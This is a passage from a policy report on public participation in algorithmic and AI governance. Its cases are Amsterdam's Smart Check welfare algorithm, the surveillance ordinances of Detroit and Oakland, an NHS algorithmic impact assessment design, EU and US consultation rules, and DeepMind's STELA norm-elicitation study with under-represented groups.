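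His technical argument was that reweighting can even out the treatment of migrants as a whole while the model still treats migrant women unfairly. If the city fixed that, migrant women in certain postcodes might still do badly. Each added characteristic also leaves fewer applicants in each group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 possible combinations, so the pilot would have had fewer than two applicants for each on average. Lighthouse Reports found a related problem in the city's own data, where reweighting by nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city hadn't checked how the model treated parents.

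De Zwart also questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do in future, which he thinks nobody can predict. This objection applies less to Smart Check than to a score for reoffending, because the model estimated whether an application already submitted contained a mistake. He made a better case in his formal recommendation, presented in early November 2023. He wrote that the algorithm carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. The council had made a similar point about proportion twenty months earlier, before the pilot.

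Others still disagree about whether governments should use risk profiling. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited systems for government ministries, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Van Trigt (2026, *Amnesty International*) reported for the magazine Binnenlands Bestuur that Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms now and lawmakers to ban them.

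### What the advice changed

The council's advice changed the model. The developers reduced the number of variables and removed age, and according to the city they took more care to demonstrate that they were using personal data responsibly. Officials had no duty to make these changes.

The pilot went ahead despite the Participation Council's advice, and the city did little to address the complaint about democratic control. It improved transparency by putting Smart Check on its public algorithm register in spring 2023. But the elected members of the city council, who could have acted on the advice, learned of the project only in March 2023, the month in which officials planned to start the pilot. The benefit recipients on the Participation Council had known about it for well over a year by then. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said its members were "being informed" rather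 than asked to vote.

openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in development, and that the city council's concerns, which reflected the Participation Council's, led to the end of the project. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city offers the case to its civil servants as an example of participation, in which the council gave "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm. The guidelines add that the project was later discontinued, but not that the council had asked for this. The journalists describe a council that "sharply criticized" the project, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts it, and that broke off contact after six months while officials carried on.

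Both accounts can be accurate about the design, but the journalists' account of the decision to stop is more convincing, because the city had the council's advice for more than a year and still ran the pilot. It did not have a bad result until late 2023. The advice may have made that result harder for politicians to excuse, but there is no good way to separate its effect from de Zwart's or from the memory of the childcare scandal.

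### Back to the caseworkers

Some of the team wanted another twelve months to improve the model. When the alderman refused, the city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Many of de Zwart's objections also apply to caseworkers, who may treat migrant women in one neighbourhood worse than others, and whose reasons cannot be read from a chart. In October 2023, the city's executive had agreed in a letter to the city's audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

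Van der Vliet said the council had always maintained that the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the demand that recipients document every change in their lives, and officials' distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply, much as parents in Stapleton's workshops had wanted agencies to use their data for something else. The city had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check and another €35,000 on Deloitte. It promised a report on bias among caseworkers, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

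The Participation Council wasn't there to press for it. In December 2023, weeks after the alderman stopped the project, the executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the city council agreed in January 2024. The official decision says only that an evaluation had found the participation system wasn't working properly, and does not connect the abolition with Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). In the meantime, the city would consult organisations that represented recipients. It has since set up a new advisory council with up to twelve seats. Under rules amended in October 2025, at least six seats are meant for recipients or representatives of their organisations, so all six could go to representatives (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

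## Police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland: public comment and required approval

Residents of Detroit and Oakland have more legal protection than those of Amsterdam, where officials were free to ignore what welfare recipients told them. In both cities, the police must publicly describe a new surveillance technology and get the elected city council's approval before buying it. In Oakland, a commission of volunteers reviews the proposal first. Detroit adopted its rule only in 2021, after residents had tried and failed to stop the police from using facial recognition.

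### Facial recognition in Detroit

Under Project Green Light, businesses such as liquor stores install cameras that send live video to the Detroit police. In 2017 the department added facial recognition under a contract with DataWorks Plus. According to Pandey and Saxena, it signed the contract without public input or a council vote. The software compares a face from a video with a database of photographs and finds the photographs that most resemble it.

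In 2019, the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, considered a policy for the software. Metro Times reports that residents urged the board to ban it, saying it would lead to false arrests. Rodd Monts of the ACLU of Michigan, who attended the packed meeting, thought that few, if any, of the residents there had come to ask for more surveillance. The board and the mayor stood by the software and said the police wouldn't abuse it. Less than a year later, officers arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and two children for a theft of watches that he hadn't committed.

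The city council considered renewing the contract on 29 September 2020. Tawana Petty, a community organiser, told the council that the police were using a technology on Black residents that was "racially biased and being banned in predominately white cities". The council renewed the contract. Council member James Tate explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available" to bring about justice.

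### The two procedures

In May 2021, Detroit's council passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance, published as the City of Detroit's *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (2021). Oakland adopted a surveillance ordinance in 2018 and amended it in January 2021 through the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021).

| | Detroit | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
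| Who proposes | A city department. The police write their report with the Board of Police Commissioners | City staff, who must tell the commission's chair before they seek money or bids |
| What they publish | A report on the technology's purpose, cost, data and effects on civil rights, at least 14 days before any hearing | A similar report, which also covers alternatives and other places' experience, and an enforceable policy on use |
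| Who reviews | Members of the public, who can comment at council meetings | The Privacy Advisory Commission, which recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. The public can then comment |
| Who decides | The city council | The city council, after considering the commission's recommendation |
| What the council must find | Benefits outweigh costs, the proposal safeguards civil rights, and no community suffers a disparate impact | Benefits outweigh costs, the proposal safeguards civil rights, and no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well |
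| What happens later | Annual reports | Annual reports, after which the council looks at costs and benefits again and can end the use |
| If the city breaks the rule | Staff face discipline | Staff face discipline, and any person can sue |

Both laws let the police skip these steps in an emergency. Oakland's defines one as a good-faith belief that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury, or that someone is about to destroy evidence of it. The police must then tell the commission what they did. Detroit's exception covers "exigent circumstances", which the ordinance doesn't define. Petty, an early supporter of the law, told BridgeDetroit that the police would supply the definition, and that the council would approve the use in closed session and could keep extending it. Pandey and Saxena repeat her criticism, which is right about the definition and the extensions but less so about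 secrecy. The police can use an unapproved technology for 30 days, and then need the council and the police board to agree to each further 30 days. Under the text the council passed, it can move only its questions after the event into closed session, and must vote to do so.

Detroit's ordinance has other gaps. It governs purchases and has no procedure for reviewing technology the police already owned, including the facial recognition that had led residents to demand a law. Read literally, it requires annual reports on use only for technology that a department bought in the previous year. Oakland, by contrast, required its staff to bring at least one existing technology to the commission each month, starting with whatever the commission thought most dangerous to civil liberties. Two years after Detroit's law passed, BridgeDetroit reported that the law had "largely failed to create oversight"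 and that advocates blamed loopholes and missing data.

### What lawsuits changed in Detroit

Detroit broke its new rule in 2022, when the police wanted to extend and expand their use of ShotSpotter, a system of sensors that locates gunshots. The city posted the required report too late for several of the meetings at which council members discussed the contracts. According to the Michigan Chronicle, these included the session at which they approved the extension.

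Residents of a precinct with the sensors sued. BridgeDetroit reported that the city's lawyer, Charles Raimi, argued that the council could have shown "complete disregard" for the ordinance and still approved the contract. The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled against the city in October 2025. Judge Swartzle (2025) wrote that the city had adopted the procedure because surveillance technology is inherently invasive, and then hadn't followed it.

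The court victory may have little practical effect. The court said it was "not at all clear there is any remedy" and left a lower court to decide whether the contracts could stand. By then three years had passed since the vote, and the $7 million expansion contract was due to expire in June 2026, according to BridgeDetroit. The city says it can keep using ShotSpotter. Police have since said they will seek bids to replace it (The Detroit News' *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech*).

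Detroit had also argued that the residents couldn't sue because their interest in the case was the same as any other citizen's. The trial judge rejected this argument, but a separate opinion in the Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) took up the question again. Oakland's ordinance avoids the problem by treating any violation as an injury and allowing any person to sue over it. People whose data the city has misused can claim at least $1,000 each.

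Williams's lawsuit over his arrest achieved more. Detroit settled it in June 2024 for $300,000 and accepted limits on how the police use facial recognition. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* sets out the main ones. Officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a match, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one. They also may not hold a lineup because of a match alone. Lineups are restricted because the software has already searched for the person who looks most like the culprit. A witness who then sees that person's photograph among five strangers is likely to choose it even if the person is innocent, so the choice seems to confirm the match but adds very little evidence. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, lineups of this kind led to all three known wrongful arrests involving the technology in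 Detroit. All three people arrested were Black.

The police must also train officers, tell defence lawyers when they have used the technology, and review their cases from 2017 to 2023. The department had tightened its own rules after Williams's arrest and again in August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said that officers had wrongly accused her. The department can rewrite those rules, but a federal court can enforce the settlement for four years, as Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) explains.

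The settlement still gives residents less than they asked for in 2019, because the police keep the technology. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) praises the new rules but calls any police use of facial recognition "deeply problematic". Williams could sue only because the police had already arrested him, the kind of harm residents had hoped to prevent.

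### How Oakland's commission has fared

Oakland's commission grew out of a campaign against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub that officials planned at the city's port. The City of Oakland proposed a body of nine members, at least six of them residents. The mayor would appoint the members and the council would approve them. An earlier advisory committee had shown that the idea could work by developing a policy for the police's thermal cameras in two meetings. The council adopted that policy in October 2015.

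In January 2021, Oakland's council voted 8–0 to extend its existing ban on face recognition to other biometric surveillance and to predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The amendment's preamble gives as one reason that arrest data "can encode patterns of racist policing behavior". Oakland's rules would have prohibited the software that Detroit's council had renewed four months earlier.

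The commission had difficulty getting the police to cooperate. In 2021 its chair, Brian Hofer, and his organisation, Secure Justice, sued the city, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena note that the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to gather information from departments. If the commission makes no recommendation on a new technology within 90 days, staff may take the proposal to the council without one, so a department may lose nothing by answering slowly.

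Much of the commission's work is routine. In April 2026 it sent the council a favourable report on a police tool that shows whom a suspect communicates with but not what they say (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026)). A more serious test of its advice came in 2025, when the police proposed a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read passing cars' number plates.

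About 290 of these cameras were already in use in the city. The California Highway Patrol hired Flock in 2024 to install cameras in Oakland and on nearby highways, and the Oakland police had an agreement to search the data, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The new contract would keep the existing cameras, add 40 that could stream live video, and let the police connect private security cameras to the network. Opponents feared that federal agents would use the data to find immigrants, or people who had come to California for an abortion or gender-affirming care.

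The commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October. Hofer and another member, Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards. Local News Matters reports that they blamed the growing emphasis on mass surveillance in the council and the commission. In November Hofer sued the city again, alleging that the police had failed to follow their own rules for preventing agencies in other states from accessing the data. The next day more than 100 people signed up to speak to the council's public safety committee, most of them against the contract. The committee split 2–2.

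In December another committee sent the proposal to the full council, although observers had expected an amended version to go back to the first committee. The council heard 145 speakers and approved it 7–1. Piedmont Exedra reports that members added safeguards against sharing data outside the state and required five independent audits over the two years. Rowena Brown, one of the two members who had voted no in committee, proposed some of these changes and voted yes. The objections led to more privacy protections but didn't stop the purchase. One commenter wrote to the City of Oakland to ask why the council was ignoring risks that its own privacy experts had identified.

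The police told the council that camera data had led to 98 arrests and the recovery of 29 guns since July 2024, and credited the cameras with deterring homicides and carjackings. These figures don't show how many arrests the police would have made without the cameras, and crime can fall for many other reasons. The annual report required by the ordinance has since given a better idea of the scale of the surveillance. According to the Oakland Observer, a local reporter interviewed in the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the police captured about 638 million number plates in 2025. That is roughly 6.5 million for each of the 98 arrests, even though the arrests cover a longer period. Nobody looks at most of these records, and a photograph of a number plate burdens a driver far less than an investigation burdens a welfare applicant. But the council needed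 both the arrest and plate counts to weigh the cameras' benefits against their harms, and it voted before the full year's plate count existed.

The same reporter says that agencies outside California could view the data in 2025. In November, a police lieutenant had assured the committee that the department had blocked such access from the start. If the reporter is right, Hofer's complaint was justified, and the yearly review exposed a problem that three hours of public comment could not.

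The city also hadn't signed the contract by late August 2026, more than eight months after the vote. The reporter suspected that the police were still using the cameras through the Highway Patrol, and didn't know why the city was waiting. One theory was that it wanted to see how pending lawsuits turned out. The extra cameras hadn't arrived, so the contract's supporters hadn't got what they won either.

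### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena offer a general explanation for why public testimony often changes little. They borrow the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify the things they govern in order to administer them. An agency that has to show it consulted people needs something it can count or file, such as attendance figures, coded comments and compliance reports, and it settles on these categories before anyone speaks. A request to delete camera footage sooner will fit one of them, but a refusal or an objection to the premise of the system probably won't, so the agency leaves it out of the record and never has to answer it. Pandey and Saxena also found this legibility trap in Allegheny County's documents. They think that even sincere officials and skilled facilitators can't escape it, because the categories themselves cause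 the problem.

The two researchers closely read 22 documents, eight about the Allegheny screening tool and seven each about Detroit and Oakland. Each set includes one document by a community group, for comparison with the official ones. They coded the documents in five categories. *Voice representation* is whether residents appear in their own words, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all. *Input language* is the wording used for what residents contributed, such as "feedback" or "opposition". *Decision language* is the wording officials use to justify what they did. *Structural position* is where residents appear in a document, such as in the main argument or an appendix. *Absence markers* are claims that residents demonstrably made elsewhere but that the official document leaves out. Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they did not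 report how often they had agreed.

They also use Kelly Oliver's distinction between testimony and witnessing. In their version, testimony consists of the preferences and concerns that a public hearing is set up to collect and a clerk can summarise. Witnessing means speaking about a structural harm as someone subject to it, whether or not the agenda has a place for it. A clerk could have recorded Petty as opposed to the contract, but that record would have left out her description of what it meant for a majority-Black city to adopt a technology that whiter cities were banning.

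Oliver holds that people maintain their sense of themselves as agents partly by addressing others and getting a response. Pandey and Saxena infer that an institution that keeps collecting testimony without responding further harms people, whatever it decides about the cameras. Their main evidence is Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted" by the fight for transparency. They insist that this is more than the ordinary tiredness of campaigning, but one remark isn't enough to show that. Petty had also received a response of sorts, an ordinance that she had supported early on but found too weak.

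### Unrecorded or outvoted

Pandey and Saxena say their argument would be refuted by a single case in which co-design, without any outside legal authority, made an agency answerable to a community for an AI system in use. They found none in the literature they reviewed. Such a case would test whether participation works without legal power, but not their separate claim about records. One could test that claim by checking whether refusals that officials recorded had more effect than unrecorded ones.

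Several facts about Oakland are hard to reconcile with Pandey and Saxena's statement that the demand for non-deployment is absent from every official record. One of the three recommendations the commission can make is "reject", and everyone involved in the Flock debate knew that it had voted against the contract. The ordinance as amended in 2021, which is among the 22 documents, bans two kinds of technology and lists racist policing as a reason.

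They do treat Oakland as a partial escape from the trap, and credit four conditions: the law established a power of refusal in advance, the reviewer is independent of the agency, the agency bears the burden of proof, and review happens every year. This is somewhat generous. The council holds the power of refusal, and the mayor appoints the reviewers. The burden of proof also weakens after 90 days, when a proposal can go ahead without the reviewers' advice.

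The Flock vote fits the theory poorly because the council overrode a refusal that was on the record. Pandey and Saxena could reply that the trap had moved, as they say about the documents withheld in 2021. But if officials are in the trap both when they lose an objection and when they record and overrule it, almost any unwelcome decision would confirm the theory. Arnstein's older explanation, that the people consulted didn't have the power to decide, is simpler and covers both cases.

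The evidence from Detroit is also weaker than it looks, because Pandey and Saxena analyse the 2020 hearing through a news report by the radio station WDET. A reporter chose which of Petty's and Tate's words to include, so the report can't establish that the council never engaged with what Petty said. Even a full transcript might not show whether members missed her point or understood it and disagreed.

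The legibility trap better explains how institutions describe a consultation afterwards. When Amsterdam's officials went ahead with the pilot, they knew the Participation Council had demanded that they stop. They left this demand out only later, in their guidelines for civil servants. Anyone who learns from those guidelines will get a misleading idea of what participants tend to say.

### Weighing testimony against a wish for safety

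A council that hears an objection and outvotes it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Its members also represent residents who want cameras, some of whom have little power themselves. Tuan Ngo, a Vietnamese immigrant, told Oakland's council that the cameras protected immigrants' businesses from robbers. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation, among the contract's supporters. In Detroit, many of the crime victims Tate had in mind were presumably Black. Against the Oakland contract, the Stop Flock Coalition's *Tell City Council* counts more than 5,000 letters of concern. Flock and the coalition are both interested parties, and neither letters nor speakers at a hearing are a representative sample of a city.

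Council members can reasonably weigh one resident's dislike of cameras against another's fear of robbery. But Petty objected that the police were using a biased tool on Black residents, and the number of people who want the tool does not answer that objection. Both cities' ordinances reflect this difference by requiring the council to make two separate findings, that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the proposal safeguards civil rights. Detroit's council was under no such requirement in 2020, and the part of Tate's reasoning that WDET reported dealt only with the benefits. To answer Petty, he would have had to say whether the software misidentified Black people more often than others, and what would protect them when it did. In 2024, the police accepted binding rules on such protections as part of a settlement with a man they had wrongly arrested.

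## Consultation within impact assessments: an NHS design and the EU AI Act

Oakland's police can't buy a surveillance technology until the elected council approves it. Few organisations that use AI face a rule like that. Many only have to write an impact assessment, and they can often do so without talking to anyone the system will affect. One way to change this is to make consultation a mandatory step in the assessment.

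### A condition on access to scans

The most detailed plan of this kind is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022). The Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, designed it for the NHS AI Lab, which promoted AI in England's health service. The Lab was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a database of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Companies and researchers would apply to use the images to train or test AI models, and the NHS could refuse any applicant who hadn't completed the assessment.

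The process has seven steps. First, the applicant's team spends a few hours on a questionnaire about the best and worst outcomes its system could have, who might be harmed, and what the team would do about it. A data access committee then screens the applications. At a workshop, patients and members of the public question the applicants who passed, and each team revises its answers in response. The committee decides whether to grant access, the Lab publishes the finished assessment, and the team updates it after two years or whenever the system changes significantly.

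The screening step can penalize teams for disclosing risks. One suggested criterion is that the answers don't identify any unacceptable impact that would put patients or clinicians at severe risk. A team that described such a risk could therefore be turned away before any patient saw its application. If the team left the risk out, it would go through, and the workshop would have to uncover the risk.

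For the workshops, the Lab would recruit a paid panel of 25 to 30 people, mainly from groups that such exercises tend to miss, and give them a two-hour introduction to AI and the platform. Eight to 12 of them would consider each application in a session of about three hours.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | Introductions |
| 20 | The developers explain in plain English what their system does, whom it will affect and what harms they have considered |
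| 20 | The panel asks questions |
| 45–60 | The panel discusses the developers' best and worst cases and adds harms of its own |
| 25 | The panel groups the harms and votes on which matter most |
| 10 | The developers read the results while the panel takes a break |
| 25 | The developers ask the panel questions and explain what they will do next |
| 5 | Close |

The developers only watch during the two central sessions, unless the facilitator asks them for a fact. An independent expert on technology and society helps panel members with anything they don't understand. A rapporteur writes an account of the discussion, and the panel checks it.

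Suppose a company wants scans to train a model that spots early signs of lung cancer. Its team would probably list missed cancers and false alarms as risks. A panel member whose father waited two months for a second scan might ask who will tell patients about a suspicious spot, and whether the hospital has enough scanners to follow up every case. The company can't fix a shortage of scanners, but it could show doctors only the spots that need urgent attention.

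After the workshop, the panel has two to four weeks to comment on the developers' plans for reducing the harms. It can also state on the record whether the system should go ahead at all. The committee then compares the rapporteur's account with the revised assessment to check for concerns the developers left out.

The panel only advises, much like Amsterdam's Participation Council, but the developers have to satisfy a separate committee that can deny them the data. This is a clear advantage over Amsterdam, where the officials who received the council's advice were the ones who wanted the algorithm. But the committee can't stop the developers from building the system with images from elsewhere, and only two of its 11 or more members would represent patients. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that this could weaken patients' ability to pass judgement. It also says a body independent of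 the NHS should ideally run the workshops, but gives the job to the NHS AI Lab, whose purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI.

### A trial without published results

HTN's *NHS to trial framework for assessing the impact of AI* (2022) reported that the NHS would use the assessment for the planned platform and for an existing database of chest images from the Covid-19 pandemic. Ipsos (2022), which was running a separate public dialogue for the Lab, gave spring 2022 as the start of the trial.

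It isn't clear whether a panel ever questioned an applicant. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, describes the AI programme as completed but the assessment as still "being trialled". The page links to the original report, user guide and template, but not to any findings. Neither the NHS nor the Institute appears to have published any. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* summarises a 2024 review of the Lab's work without mentioning the assessment.

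Money may have been a factor in the trial's end. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that the committee had no legal basis, so it could collapse if the NHS spent its funds elsewhere. The government later cut the NHS AI Lab's budget from a promised £250 million to £139 million, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m*, though nobody has said that the cut ended the trial.

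The Institute's lessons came from designing the process, which included 20 interviews with NHS staff, developers and other experts. An early version told applicants to run their own workshops. Small firms said they couldn't, and one interviewee wondered why patients would want to talk to a company nobody had heard of. The Institute also worried that applicants would play down criticism of their own products, so it had the Lab run the workshops instead. These lessons are useful for deciding who should organise a consultation, but they don't show whether a three-hour workshop finds harms that developers miss, or whether developers change anything as a result.

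### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires impact assessments but not consultation. Under Article 27, certain organisations must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. This applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, except when the system helps to run critical infrastructure such as the water supply. It also applies to banks that score people's creditworthiness and insurers that use AI to price life or health insurance. The benefits office would probably have to write an assessment if it were in the EU, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits.

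The office would have to describe how it will use the score, for how long and how often. It would also have to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer, explain how staff will oversee the system, and say what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It would have to send the results to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval.

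The article doesn't require the office to speak to any claimants. Only recital 96, part of the Act's preamble, addresses such consultation. It says that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

The European Parliament wanted stronger requirements than those in the final Act. The assessment entered the Act through Parliament's 2023 negotiating text (Technology's Legal Edge, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the EU AI Act*, 2024), which covered private companies much more widely. That text would have required all but small and medium-sized organisations to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. An organisation that couldn't find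 a way to reduce the risks would have had to refrain from using the system.

Even Parliament's version might not have led an office to consult claimants. Its examples of representatives were equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, data protection agencies, and trade unions and employers' organisations. An office could have written to all of them, waited six weeks and still not learned why people in one building keep changing address. But Parliament's version would have given somebody outside the office a chance to object before the score was in use, which the final text does not.

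Data protection law partly fills the gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to carry out a separate assessment before risky uses of personal data, and to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". A 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets an organisation copy relevant parts of one assessment into the other. The benefits office could therefore reuse any answers claimants had given about their data, but if it had decided that asking them wasn't appropriate, Article 27 wouldn't require it to ask. The article also lets the office rely in similar cases on an earlier assessment, or on one by the company that supplied the score, which would know even less about the office's claimants.

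The duty in Article 27 doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The final version came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the high-risk uses on the Act's list as 2 December 2027.

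### Four months of a stronger rule in the United States

The US federal government briefly went further than the EU. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which required federal agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that could affect people's rights, and to use the feedback in their decisions. If the feedback led an agency to conclude that a system would do more harm than good, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

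The rule was still fairly easy to satisfy. An agency could hold a public hearing, but it could instead invite written comments, watch people try out the system or collect customer feedback after a transaction. Its chief AI officer could waive the requirement if it would seriously impede critical work, and the agency itself judged whether the harm outweighed the good.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. In April 2025, after a change of president, the Office replaced the memorandum with M-25-21. The new memorandum keeps impact assessments for high-impact AI but refers to feedback from "end users and the public" instead of affected communities. For a fraud score, the end users are the caseworkers who read it. Claimants are part of the public, but an agency could collect comments from caseworkers and put a form on its website without approaching any claimants.

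### What moves officials to ask

Where the law lets officials choose whether to consult people, their reasons for doing so matter. Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) examines those reasons in British central government, focusing on justice and education, where defendants and pupils can't easily go elsewhere if they dislike how an institution treats them. The researchers interviewed eight civil servants and specialists in public participation, first asking them to complete an invented story so that they could be candid without describing their own departments.

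Most interviewees said their colleagues were afraid of risk. Civil servants worried about what would happen if they opened their work to the public and the press. Time and money were obstacles too, but interviewees saw budgets partly as a sign of how much senior leaders valued the work. Departments were more likely to involve people when somebody senior supported it, set money aside and could explain what the department would gain. Some interviewees saw an opportunity in the government's push for AI, because a few well-designed exercises might persuade the rest of the civil service that consultation was worth doing.

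Eight people are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and because all eight had worked on participation projects, the group leaves out officials who see no point in consultation. The group's account is still plausible, and it implies that officials who fear scrutiny will be most tempted to skip consultation for the systems people are most likely to object to.

Connected by Data recommends realistic budgets, specialist staff, training, independent evaluation and career rewards for officials who do this work, but its recommendations don't include a legal duty. Officials could adopt all of them without legislation, but a department could also drop them as soon as the senior person backing them left.

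Commercial developers describe similar problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) draws on interviews with three outside experts and nine people who worked on public participation at AI companies. Companies involved the public only occasionally and had no common standards for doing so. Staff who wanted to do more lacked resources, were cut off from product teams and had managers with other priorities.

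### Whether to leave it to discretion

Cost and delay are decent arguments for letting organisations decide when to consult. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated recruitment, administration and pay for a panel considering five applications at between £18,800 and £27,700, or roughly £3,800 to £5,500 per application, before staff time and venues. That would be a noticeable expense for a university team with a small grant, if it had to pay. With workshops every three months, an applicant might also wait most of a quarter for a place and then another month for comments, delaying a tool that could help patients.

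People also get tired of being consulted. A disability charity with two employees might receive requests from a hospital, a council, a benefits office and a software company in the same month, each with its own forms. If the law required consultation on every system, even appointment reminders, such groups might have less time for the cases that matter. Organisations might also learn to meet the requirement with as little effort as possible, for example by running a survey and not reading the responses.

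The cost argument is the weakest of these for important public systems. The NHS estimate assumes that all 30 panel members attend all five workshops, but the design allows at most 12 at each. Paying only those who attend would reduce the estimate to about £2,200 to £3,300 per application. If officials listened, a consultation costing 1 per cent of the roughly €500,000 Amsterdam spent on Smart Check would be worth the money even if it had only a small chance of stopping such a project early.

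Delay and fatigue are better reasons to consult selectively, but they don't justify letting the organisation itself choose when to consult. The NHS AI Lab suggested sending only some applications to a workshop. The Ada Lovelace Institute replied that picking the risky applications in advance means guessing what the workshop would find, and is likely to favour harms that experts already understand. It proposed holding workshops for every application at first and becoming more selective once the committee had some experience. It also suggested that similar projects could share a workshop. A standing, paid panel reduces the number of requests made to small charities, and people may tire less quickly when they can see what happened to their previous answers.

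A law could also exempt minor systems and require everyone else either to consult or to publish a reason for not consulting, which a regulator could reject. The benefits office would then have to explain in public why it hadn't asked claimants about a score that could stop their payments, whereas the wording "where appropriate" lets it skip consultation without telling anyone. The office might have a good reason for not consulting, such as an urgent need to replace software that was paying people the wrong amount.

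## Writing rules for chatbots with under-represented groups: the STELA study

A hospital that wants a lung cancer model can work out which patients to ask about it, but the developer of a general chatbot can't identify such a group because people use the chatbot for tasks as different as homework, job applications and questions about their benefits. The developer instead writes one set of rules for how the chatbot should behave and trains it to follow them.

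*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a way of getting such rules from marginalised groups. All six authors worked at Google DeepMind, and three had co-written *Power to the People?* with Birhane. Their method, which they call norm elicitation, uses discussion to draw out the rules people think a system should follow.

### The conversations and the groups

The team first created sample conversations for participants to react to. Four outside experts, from fields such as journalism and civil rights law, listed themes and examples of hateful speech against each group, such as calling Latino people in the United States "illegals". The researchers turned the themes into prompts for a language model, which played both sides of a conversation in which a user tries to get a chatbot to say something offensive. To get borderline cases, they included phrases such as "subtly imply"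 or "well-meaning but" in many prompts. They generated hundreds of conversations per theme, set aside the plainly harmless and the very toxic ones, and kept six to ten for each session.

Between December 2022 and March 2023, the researchers ran eight video sessions with 44 people, two sessions for each of four groups: women (12), Southeast Asians (12), African Americans (11) and Latinos (9). Each participant received $150. Before the session, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate the chatbot's answers were and gave their reasons. A moderator then led a 90-minute discussion, and participants rated each conversation again after talking about it. The article doesn't report the results of these ratings, which could have shown whether discussion changed anyone's mind. In each group's first session, the moderator also asked which themes were missing, and the researchers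 used the answers when choosing conversations for the second.

### From a remark to a rule

In one conversation that the Southeast Asian participants read, a user from a rural part of the region asks about scholarships for a computer science PhD at Berkeley. The chatbot says they would probably qualify. The user then mentions working as a software engineer for five years, and the chatbot replies that they are "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't "make a determination" and sent the user somewhere that could. Another comment was that a hasty no might discourage someone from going into higher education.

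Two researchers took notes during the sessions, then separately turned the complaints and suggestions into provisional rules. They compared their lists and kept every rule that either had found. The Southeast Asian sessions produced the provisional rule "Chatbot should not assume the user's preferences", and the Latino and women's sessions produced similar ones. The team merged the three into a rule that the chatbot shouldn't assume anything about the user, such as their identity, preferences or intentions, "unless explicitly stated". Bergman and colleagues cite the scholarship remark as an example of participants objecting to such assumptions, though they don't say which remarks led to which rule. Finally, four experts checked whether the rules were clear and faithful to what participants had said. The finished list had 38 rules.

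The scholarship answer would break the rule, since the user never claimed to be well off. But the rule doesn't explain why the mistake matters. Suppose the benefits office's chatbot told a claimant who had just moved that she no longer qualified. A developer who knew only the rule might think this no worse than guessing her favourite colour. The developer would have learned from the participants' reasons that people may give up on something they are entitled to. The team kept those reasons and suggests using them in the guidelines for people who rate chatbots' answers.

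### The comparison with developers' rules

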